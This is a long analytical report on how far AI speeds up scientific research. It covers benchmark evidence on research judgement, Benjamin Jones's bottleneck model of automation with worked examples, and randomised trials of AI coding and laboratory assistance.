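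For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn then ran a version in which the model could not see its scores or how it would be scored. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had also been able to see their scores, and might have lost just as much efficiency without them. Still, both models' efficiency fell by about half, as one would expect if easy checking matters a great deal.

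### Prediction from large datasets

AI has been ahead of older methods for longest in narrow prediction tasks, such as weather forecasting. Traditionally, a supercomputer starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves equations of physics step by step. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, instead learned from about four decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it repeats this prediction to forecast further. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 percent of the quantities tested. The Centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

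Weather forecasting has all three properties to an unusual degree. The inputs and outputs are numbers, the records go back decades, and every forecast gets checked within days at no extra cost. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, had similar advantages. But GraphCast can't suggest a new theory of storms, and it depends on older science, because a physics-based model helped fill the gaps in the records it learned from. Many research questions also lack such an archive. For example, a chemist with 40 measurements of a new material has too little data to train a similar model.

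### Analysing results and writing them up

AI is good at the coding that makes up much of data analysis, but it is worse at deciding what a result means. In the *TasteVal* transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. A standing instruction to repeat runs might fix this habit, but the researcher would have to know to give it.

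AI is getting good at writing papers early because training data is plentiful and drafts are quick to check. The author already knows what the experiment found, so checking a draft takes little longer than reading it. Iyer reports that drafting an introduction or restructuring a discussion now takes hours instead of days, and cites an estimate that AI contributed to roughly 10 percent of papers across 300 journals. But AI can write fluent text that contains false statements, so *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a test based on 51 recent conference papers, evaluates invented content as well as presentation.

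### Choosing what to pursue

The evidence on research judgement is more mixed, and some of it is easy to misread. Anthropic examined 129 working sessions in which one of its researchers took a detour that turned out badly. It showed Claude models the work up to the detour and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

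These were all moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which makes the researcher easier to beat. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. At these rates of 64 and 20 percent, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of a researcher's decisions were like the ones that went wrong. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is good evidence that the models have improved, but it does not show that AI has better judgement than researchers.

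A much larger test had less favourable results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on advances that came after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four technical approaches had worked in 79 percent of cases, against 25 percent for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model got more than 53 percent right, which is below the 57 percent that answering "no" every time would have scored.

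This looks like a serious weakness, since a researcher choosing a project has to judge whether it can work. But part of the difficulty may lie in telling two very similar claims apart, because many of the questions describe a real result with one detail changed. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 percent on advances from before its training data ended, where it needed no foresight. People can do better, at least in AI research. On 100 advances in that field, people got 73 percent right and GPT-4o got 52.5 percent with the same background material. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after the events had happened, although they had instructions to skip any they recognised. None of the six models is newer than GPT-5.4, so we can learn little from CUSP about the best models of late 2026.

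*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on 80 pairs of possible next steps, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers. One step in each pair was the original authors' recommendation. The models chose it between 45 and 67.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A model that chose the other step wasn't necessarily wrong, because nobody knows whether that step would have worked better.

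### Is research judgement a lasting human advantage?

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect human judgement to remain indispensable in at least some stages of research for about ten years. They take judgement to include sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, and guessing at causes when data are scarce. They present the forecast as an assumption rather than a finding, and accept that AI may eventually acquire the skill. Iyer suggests this might take a long time because developers can train a model to code by letting it try millions of times, but they can't rerun the history of science to see which questions would have been worth pursuing.

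Iyer also borrows two METR researchers' comparison of AI to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. Once those branches are bare, running the robot longer yields no more apples. On this view, AI will exhaust the easy improvements in each field and leave the hard ideas to people.

Anthropic considers the opposite view, that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. There is some evidence that models can learn it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on signals such as citations to judge which of two papers is better. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found that leading models judged untested ideas at close to chance when only prompted, but that models could learn to do better from records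 of institutions' past decisions. But citations partly follow fashion, and a model trained on a committee's decisions will also learn the committee's prejudices.

People disagree partly because they use one word for two skills, choosing the next experiment on a given problem and choosing which problem to work on. Developers can train models to choose experiments because feedback arrives within hours or days, and on small machine-learning problems the best model already seems to beat experts. Jaffe and Sherburn find that models' efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Choosing problems may bring no clear feedback for years, and *TasteVal* does not measure it. By 2030, AI will probably match experts at choosing experiments in fields where the experiments run on computers,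 but whether it will match them at choosing problems is much less certain. In July 2026, after a year of rapid progress, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its own researchers and engineers.

### The order so far

Of the three properties, being easy to check seems to matter most. Choosing a research problem has the other two, since it is digital work and the literature is full of past choices to learn from, yet AI is still weak at it. But the properties don't guarantee success, as the 30 percent score on scientific computing shows. Benchmarks are also easiest to build for tasks that are easy to check, so AI's ability at other tasks is less well measured and could be better or worse than it looks.

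The table ranks tasks by how close AI is to matching an expert while working with little supervision. Neighbouring tasks could easily swap places. Experiments in a physical laboratory would rank much lower than those run on a computer.

| Rank | Task | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prediction from large datasets | Narrow tools already beat older methods where long records exist and outcomes soon become known. |
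| 2 | Coding | Tests check the result automatically and example code is plentiful, but specialised scientific software remains difficult. |
| 3 | Running a specified experiment on a computer | Agents reproduce nearly all papers in CORE-Bench, but often fail when data or code are missing. |
| 4 | Writing | Training text is abundant and authors can check drafts quickly, though fluent prose can hide errors. |
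| 5 | Literature search | Checking a cited paper is quick, but finding out what the AI missed is slow. |
| 6 | Analysis | AI does the calculations well, but is worse than experts at telling a real effect from noise. |
| 7 | Hypothesis generation | AI does well when it can test ideas against a score, and worse at turning a broad direction into a concrete approach. |
| 8 | Choosing what to pursue | Feedback may take years, and models still do poorly against researchers' good decisions. |

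## How much does a gain on some tasks speed up a whole field?

AI is good at some research tasks and poor at others, so the gain for a whole field depends on how those tasks combine. Benjamin Jones's model of this applies to any field, from cancer drugs to software. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows that some very large improvements in AI produce surprisingly small gains for a field.

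### Averages that favour the slowest task

Jones treats research as a large collection of tasks. Designing a cancer drug, for example, involves identifying a mutation, working out the structure of the protein it affects, finding a compound that disrupts the protein, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. People can do all of these tasks and machines can do some. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

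Three quantities determine how fast the field moves: the automation share, the average productivity of machines at the tasks they do, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones represents by θ (the Greek letter theta). If *r* is the amount of work a laboratory gets done on each task, progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ).

Mathematicians call this a generalised mean because changing θ gives different kinds of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As θ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the smallest number in the list.

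Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, with an output of 1 on each, and AI raises the output of one task to 100. The arithmetic mean of the two outputs rises to 50.5, the geometric mean to 10 and the harmonic mean to 1.98. Even infinite output on that task would raise the harmonic mean only to 2, which Jones describes as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a public talk about the model.

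The right average depends on the work. An exam uses the arithmetic mean, so 98 percent is an excellent score, but a rocket with 98 percent of its parts working may not fly. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, θ can't be above 0.

The harmonic mean also appears in computer science as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a whole program from the speeds of its parts. If the part that takes a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *k* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*). The same arithmetic applies to a research project with 10 weeks of computing followed by 20 weeks in the laboratory. Making the computing ten times as fast shortens the project from 30 weeks to 21, a speed-up factor of 1.43. If the computing took no time, the factor would be 1.5.

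### What happens when the money moves

Amdahl's law takes the work as given, but a laboratory that saves money on computing can spend it on the slow tasks. Jones assumes that the laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it in the way that produces the most progress. At θ = −1, the best division gives each task money in proportion to the square root of its unit cost, and progress per dollar is proportional to

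1/(sum of the square roots of the unit costs)².

Suppose machines take a third of the budget, so their tasks also make up a third of the sum in brackets. If machines become infinitely productive, those tasks cost nothing, the sum falls to two thirds of its old value, and progress rises by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the other 1.5 comes from the human tasks, which used to get two thirds of the budget and now get all of it.

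The one-third figure comes from American and OECD statistics, in which pay accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending. Jones points out that this overstates AI's share, because the remaining third also covers buildings and materials. He so also considers a case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the other half, such as running telescopes and particle accelerators, doesn't change. In that case, infinitely productive AI raises progress by a factor of 1.44.

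### Taking over more tasks

So far people have kept all their tasks. Jones's most general formula also lets machines take some of them over. At θ = −1 it becomes

progress multiple = 1/(*n* × *s*/√λ + ρ(1 − *s*))².

Here *s* is the machines' share of spending at the start, λ is the multiple by which machine productivity rises, ρ is the fraction of human tasks that people still do afterwards, and *n* is the number of machine tasks afterwards divided by the number before. The first term in the brackets stands for machine work and the second for human work. The two terms add up to 1 before anything changes.

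In the table, machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the spending, which implies they already do four times as much per dollar as people would on the same tasks. The first row and the 50 percent row apply Jones's formula to new numbers, and the other rows are his own cases.

| Change in AI and other machines | Progress per dollar, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Machine productivity doubles and machines take over 10 percent of human tasks | 1.35 |
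| AI does half the machine tasks and becomes infinitely productive at them | 1.44 |
| All machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| Machines take over every human task, with no rise in productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 25 percent of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 50 percent of human tasks | 9 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 90 percent of human tasks | 225 |

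The last three rows show why Jones considers the automation share more important than extreme intelligence. All three assume perfect machines, yet the results range from 4 to 225 depending on how much work people still have to do. Machines, however intelligent, would have to take over roughly half of the human tasks to produce the tenfold acceleration that he calls transformative. If they took over 80 percent, a tenfold rise in their productivity would be about enough.

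*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction in a model of AI research. In that model, better technology increases the research done per unit of computing and, separately, reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Making AI more efficient therefore doesn't substitute for making it able to do more kinds of work.

In Jones's model, a larger automation share brings no gain at all if machines only just match people per dollar.

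The first row of the table is the most relevant to 2030. With *n* = 1.1, *s* = 1/3, λ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the bracket is 0.26 + 0.60 = 0.86, and the multiple is 1.35. Doubling machine productivity alone would give 1.23, and automating a tenth of the human tasks alone would give 1.07. The combined multiple is slightly more than the 1.3 or so needed to offset five years of falling research productivity across the economy. But it requires every machine to become twice as productive, including lab equipment such as microscopes. If AI does half of the existing machine tasks and only AI improves, the multiple is about 1.2, and research productivity keeps falling, though more slowly.

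Outsiders to a field can't easily judge how large its automation share could become. Epoch AI went through a standard American list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and guessed that six need only abstract reasoning, such as writing or analysis. If machines took over six of every 14 human tasks at their present productivity, the formula would give a multiple of 1.36. But the six include teaching, advising physicians and writing grant applications, so automating them would free researchers' time rather than directly speed up an experiment. Only one of the five tasks the list rates most important is among the six.

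### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these cases assume θ = −1. The main evidence for that value is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which compared the success of papers and patents by teams with different mixtures of members. If one strong and one weak researcher do as well together as two average ones, the arithmetic mean fits. If their joint work is closer to what the weaker one usually produces, θ is lower. According to Jones, the study estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

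Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but argues that the same principles apply. There are several reasons to be careful about this. A weak colleague can take up other people's time or introduce errors into their work, which is different from being slow at a separate task. Researchers also choose their co-authors, so teams with weak members may differ from other teams in ways unrelated to bottlenecks. And AI may make some tasks thousands of times cheaper, a much larger change than the usual difference between two team members. We can learn little from the estimate about what would happen that far outside the data.

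Past gains in computing are a rougher test, but they do involve machines. Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. In the San Francisco Fed talk, he estimates that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. If productivity had grown at the 0.8 percent a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since 1988, it would have risen by only half over those five decades.

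These comparisons make a θ close to 1 very hard to believe. They can't distinguish −1 from, say, −0.5, because nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, as Jones admits. The problems may also have become harder over the same period, in which case computers could have contributed a lot even if the rate of progress stayed steady.

But the exact value of θ matters less than one might expect for gains of the size that seem likely by 2030. The next table applies Jones's formula to machines that account for a third of spending and keep doing the tasks they do now.

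| Strength of bottlenecks | Machines twice as productive | Ten times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −∞ (the slowest task sets the pace) | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| θ = −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.23 | 1.68 | 2.25 |
| θ = 0 (geometric mean) | 1.26 | 2.15 | no limit |

People who disagree about θ can therefore disagree completely about superintelligence and still expect almost the same result from a doubling. For small improvements, the effect depends on the share of spending that goes to machines. If that share is a third, a 1 percent rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by about a third of 1 percent. The value of θ matters somewhat more when machines also take over human tasks. The modest case gives 1.28 with the strongest possible bottlenecks, 1.35 at θ = −1, and 1.41 at θ = −0.5.

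### Research that uses more computing

The machines' share of spending may change as AI spreads. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2023), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied this in computer vision, one of the first fields that deep learning transformed. They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 that classify images or find objects in them. They estimated how much computing went into each model and how skilled its team was, judging skill by the team's publication records. They then estimated how much computing and skill each contributed to better performance.

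A 1 percent increase in computing was associated with a 0.11 to 0.25 percent increase in the rate of progress, and a 1 percent increase in the team's skill with a 0.25 to 0.35 percent increase. These figures imply that a laboratory would get the most progress for its money by putting 29 to 44 percent of its spending into computing. Equipment and software made up about 6 percent of spending on science and engineering research at American universities in 2020. In Jones's model with θ = −1, perfect machines would raise progress by only 13 percent if their share of spending were 6 percent, but would roughly double it at 29 percent and triple it at 44 percent.

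Besiroglu and colleagues also model what would happen if all American R&D used as much computing as computer vision research does. The number of scientists grows only as fast as the population, but firms can keep adding computers. When research relies more on computers, investment speeds up progress more, and the resulting growth pays for further investment. In their model, long-run productivity growth would be 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, 1.7 to 2 times the average since 1948.

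Besiroglu and colleagues also find much weaker bottlenecks than Jones assumes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − θ) in Jones's notation, or 0.5 at θ = −1. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate values very close to 1 for computing and scientists. That corresponds to θ = 0, where there is no upper limit on what better machines could achieve. However, their method uses an approximation that is most accurate when the elasticity is near 1, so it is not a strong test of much lower values. The finding also concerns only two inputs to one kind of computer research, so it doesn't show that computing could replace a clinical trial.

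The near-doubling of growth is also a different kind of result from Jones's multiples. Part of it comes from spending more on computers, which increases total progress but not progress per dollar. The estimate also describes an economy that has already built up all the extra computing, and the study doesn't say when that would happen. Computer vision had plenty of well-labelled data, whereas in many sciences each data point requires an expensive measurement. The study is good evidence that AI can make research depend more on machines, but weak evidence about whether it will make research more efficient by 2030.

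### Can laboratories get around the slow tasks?

One objection to any bottleneck model is that people reorganise their work around the bottleneck. Jones's model already includes one way of doing this, moving money towards the slow tasks, which is why perfect machines give a factor of 2.25 in his model and only 1.5 under Amdahl's law. But his model keeps the list of tasks fixed, while real laboratories can also drop tasks, merge them or do them in a different order.

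*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gain from automation depends on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do, because every hand-off between a person and a machine takes time. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a project, and a researcher needs two hours to check the work each time AI hands it back. Checking takes six hours if the AI's steps alternate with human ones, but only two if the AI's steps are consecutive and the researcher can check just the final result. A laboratory that rearranges its work can therefore gain more than the share of tasks it automates would suggest, while one that simply adds AI to its old routine may gain less.

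Reorganisation can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers radically improved important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New instruments often create new tasks for people, such as deciding what to do with far more data.

AI might also reduce the number of experiments a field needs, which is a more serious challenge to the pessimistic cases. With AlphaFold, biologists can now often look up a predicted protein shape instead of determining it in the laboratory. Choosing experiments better can have a similar effect. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing than human experts because it chose better experiments, not because they ran faster. In Jones's terms, such an AI raises the productivity of a task it doesn't carry out, which his simpler cases leave out.

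The best attempt to measure this trade-off is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. One would expect this if computing and staff can easily replace each other, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, far above 1.

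But the largest AI models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages. Their estimate of the elasticity was then about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

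In Jones's notation, the two results correspond to θ values of about 0.6 and minus infinity, which cover almost the whole range of the argument. The data consist of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The study shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as an experiment, but it can't settle whether clever researchers, human or artificial, can do without experiments.

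The speedup varies by field. Jones expects the largest gains in work done entirely on computers, such as pure mathematics and algorithm design, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. AI can also suggest where to look in fields that rely on physical experiments. GNoME, Google DeepMind's tool for finding new materials, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were known before. But somebody still has to make each material and find out whether it is useful, so the suggestions shorten only the search.

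### How long would the gain last?

Jones's multiples describe only the initial effect. A field that progresses faster also reaches its harder problems sooner, which his model captures with a separate parameter. He infers from existing evidence on Moore's law and the wider economy that a burst of AI would raise growth more at first than later.

How quickly the gain fades depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose that every step forward takes the same effort, that the budget stays flat, and that AI makes each step 1.35 times as fast. In a field that was improving by 2 percent a year, percentage growth would at first be 1.35 times as high with AI as without it, then 1.31 times after five years and 1.15 times after fifty. In a field that was improving by 35 percent a year, that ratio would fall to 1.10 within five years. By then the field would be 22 percent further along than without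 AI, so each further step would be a smaller percentage of the total. Fading gains are therefore a minor concern for most fields by 2030, but they could matter for chips and other technologies that improve very quickly.

### The second bottleneck, in the wider economy

Jones compares the combine harvester with a family meal in a restaurant to illustrate the second part of his "double bottleneck", the drag of slow sectors on the whole economy. Farming has become far more productive, while cooking and serving a meal takes about as much work as it did 50 years ago. As food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on services whose productivity had hardly improved. Because of this effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, the sectors that improve fastest gradually become a smaller share of the economy.

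This drag takes a long time to build up. Suppose an economy has two equal halves, each with productivity growth of 1 percent a year, and AI-driven research raises growth in one half to 4 percent. If people shift their spending as θ = −1 implies, total growth falls from 2.5 percent at first to 2.4 percent after five years, 2.2 percent after thirty and about 1.5 percent after a century. The more immediate limit is that the fields where AI helps a lot may serve only a small part of the economy.

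The benefits of automation are similarly delayed. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps mainly because a task that passes to a machine then improves at the machine's rate. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar on the study, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. But an advantage of 3 points a year adds up to only 16 percent in five years, so a task that AI takes over in 2026 would bring most of its benefit after 2030, unless AI improves much faster than past machines did.

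Economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about that condition. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti expect output to be about 4 percent higher by 2040, while many people in the AI industry expect dramatic growth within years. He traces most of the gap to bottlenecks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the slow tasks. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Slow tasks hold back fast ones in all of these models. The models differ in how soon AI takes over the slow tasks, which is a question about AI that can't be answered with an economic model.

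Benjamin Jones expects a modest acceleration to bring long-run gains because growth compounds. He calculates that people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, compared with about 15 times as rich if growth stayed at 1.8 percent.

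## Do randomised trials show that AI saves researchers and engineers time?

Jones's model assumes how much time AI saves on each task, whereas randomised trials measure it. In trials so far, tasks done with AI have taken anywhere from 19 percent longer to less than half as long, depending on the AI, the task and the person. Most of the trials studied programmers, whose work is only part of R&D.

### Coding assistants in large companies

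The largest trials tested GitHub Copilot, an early kind of AI tool that suggests how to complete the code a person is writing. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave access to a randomly chosen group of their developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the three trials, which covered 4,867 developers, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. According to Relihan, less experienced developers were more likely to take up the tool and gained more from it.

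This is good evidence that even simple AI tools helped many programmers, but weak evidence about research in 2026. Copilot only suggested code, while current agents write, run and test whole programs. The larger gains for less experienced people may also matter less in R&D, where specialists do much of the work.

### Experts working on their own projects

A count of finished tasks can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by defining the tasks first and then timing each one. For their trial at METR, they recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five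 years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then usually decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

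Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. That is a speed-up factor of 0.84. The raw difference was 34 percent, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent estimate is adjusted for this.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent, so the felt and measured effects differed by about 40 percentage points. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists 38 percent. The developers misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general, since their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with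 and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for the AI and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best, as the break-even rule would predict.

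Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think the AI tools of the time could have helped a lot. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but 16 developers are too few to be sure of any one of them. Much research code is newer and smaller than the code in these projects, so the trial was probably a harder test for AI than most research programming.

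### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a similar design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table adds speed-up factors calculated from the measured changes in time.

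| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect. The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, but there were only ten of them, and the interval for the new developers overlaps heavily with theirs.

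METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, mainly because of selection effects. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

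Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, which cuts the total from 40 hours to 30.4, a saving of 24 percent. If the developer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10 percent.

Unfinished tasks can bias the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned that way. If developers give up on the longest tasks without AI, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

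This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut task time by about 6 percent overall, but by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So their expectations were somewhat informative, and the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average saving. It's unknown by how much, because nobody timed those tasks. METR also points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

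### Agents that work in parallel

Many developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. This makes each task harder to time, and some developers in METR's second trial said they struggled to report how long each one had taken.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and finishes all three after three hours by running three agents at once. If the developer records three hours for each task, the trial shows a 50 percent slowdown, even though six hours of work took only three. Recording only the minutes spent working on each task avoids this error but can leave out the time lost switching between tasks.

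METR (2026) instead used transcripts of agent sessions to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. For seven of its technical staff in January 2026, the estimated speed-up on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain because they cover only the tasks people chose to give the agent.

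### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

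There are good reasons to think these answers are too high. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at about 1.3 times. That is close to the 1.25-times speed-up that developers in the first trial thought they were getting around the same time, when AI was slowing them down. METR's own employees, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may well have been more enthusiastic than the rest. Surveys inside AI companies also rely on self-reports.

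The 40-point gap comes from 16 people using tools that are now old. It could be larger or smaller today, so subtracting 40 points from every survey answer would be a mistake.

### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems. Each participant was randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast.

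Participants in the pilot didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks, and counting only active human time reduces the problem of agents running in the background. But the pilot measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain from AI over no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were already faster than people without AI, the full gain would be more than 1.8. The task was also well suited to AI, because it involved improving a number that a computer can measure.

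The result also suggests that trials go out of date quickly. Both of METR's earlier trials tested models that most programmers have since replaced. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials, lists changing models among the method's difficulties. Others include changes in what people can do without the AI under study and differences in how skilfully they use it.

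### Trials in scientific work

Outside software, the clearest savings come from tasks in which AI prepares a draft and a person corrects it. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators copied details from the plans for medical trials into a spreadsheet. Each worked on one plan with an empty spreadsheet and on another with a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in. The median time fell from 150 minutes to 90, a speed-up of 1.7. The mean fell less, from about 168 minutes to 121, a speed-up of 1.4. The experiment was small and the task was narrow, but the work resembles the data extraction that researchers do when they review the literature. The gain is roughly similar to that in the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, where reproducing published results took about twice as long without an agent.

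Results from laboratory work have been less encouraging. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

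In the AI group, 69 percent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in success rates fell just short. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

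Unlike the programmers, these users became less convinced over time that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The implications for working biologists are unclear, because they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. The trial cost $1.9 million, so repeating it with better models would be expensive, although METR (2026) notes that a leading biology benchmark costs about as much.

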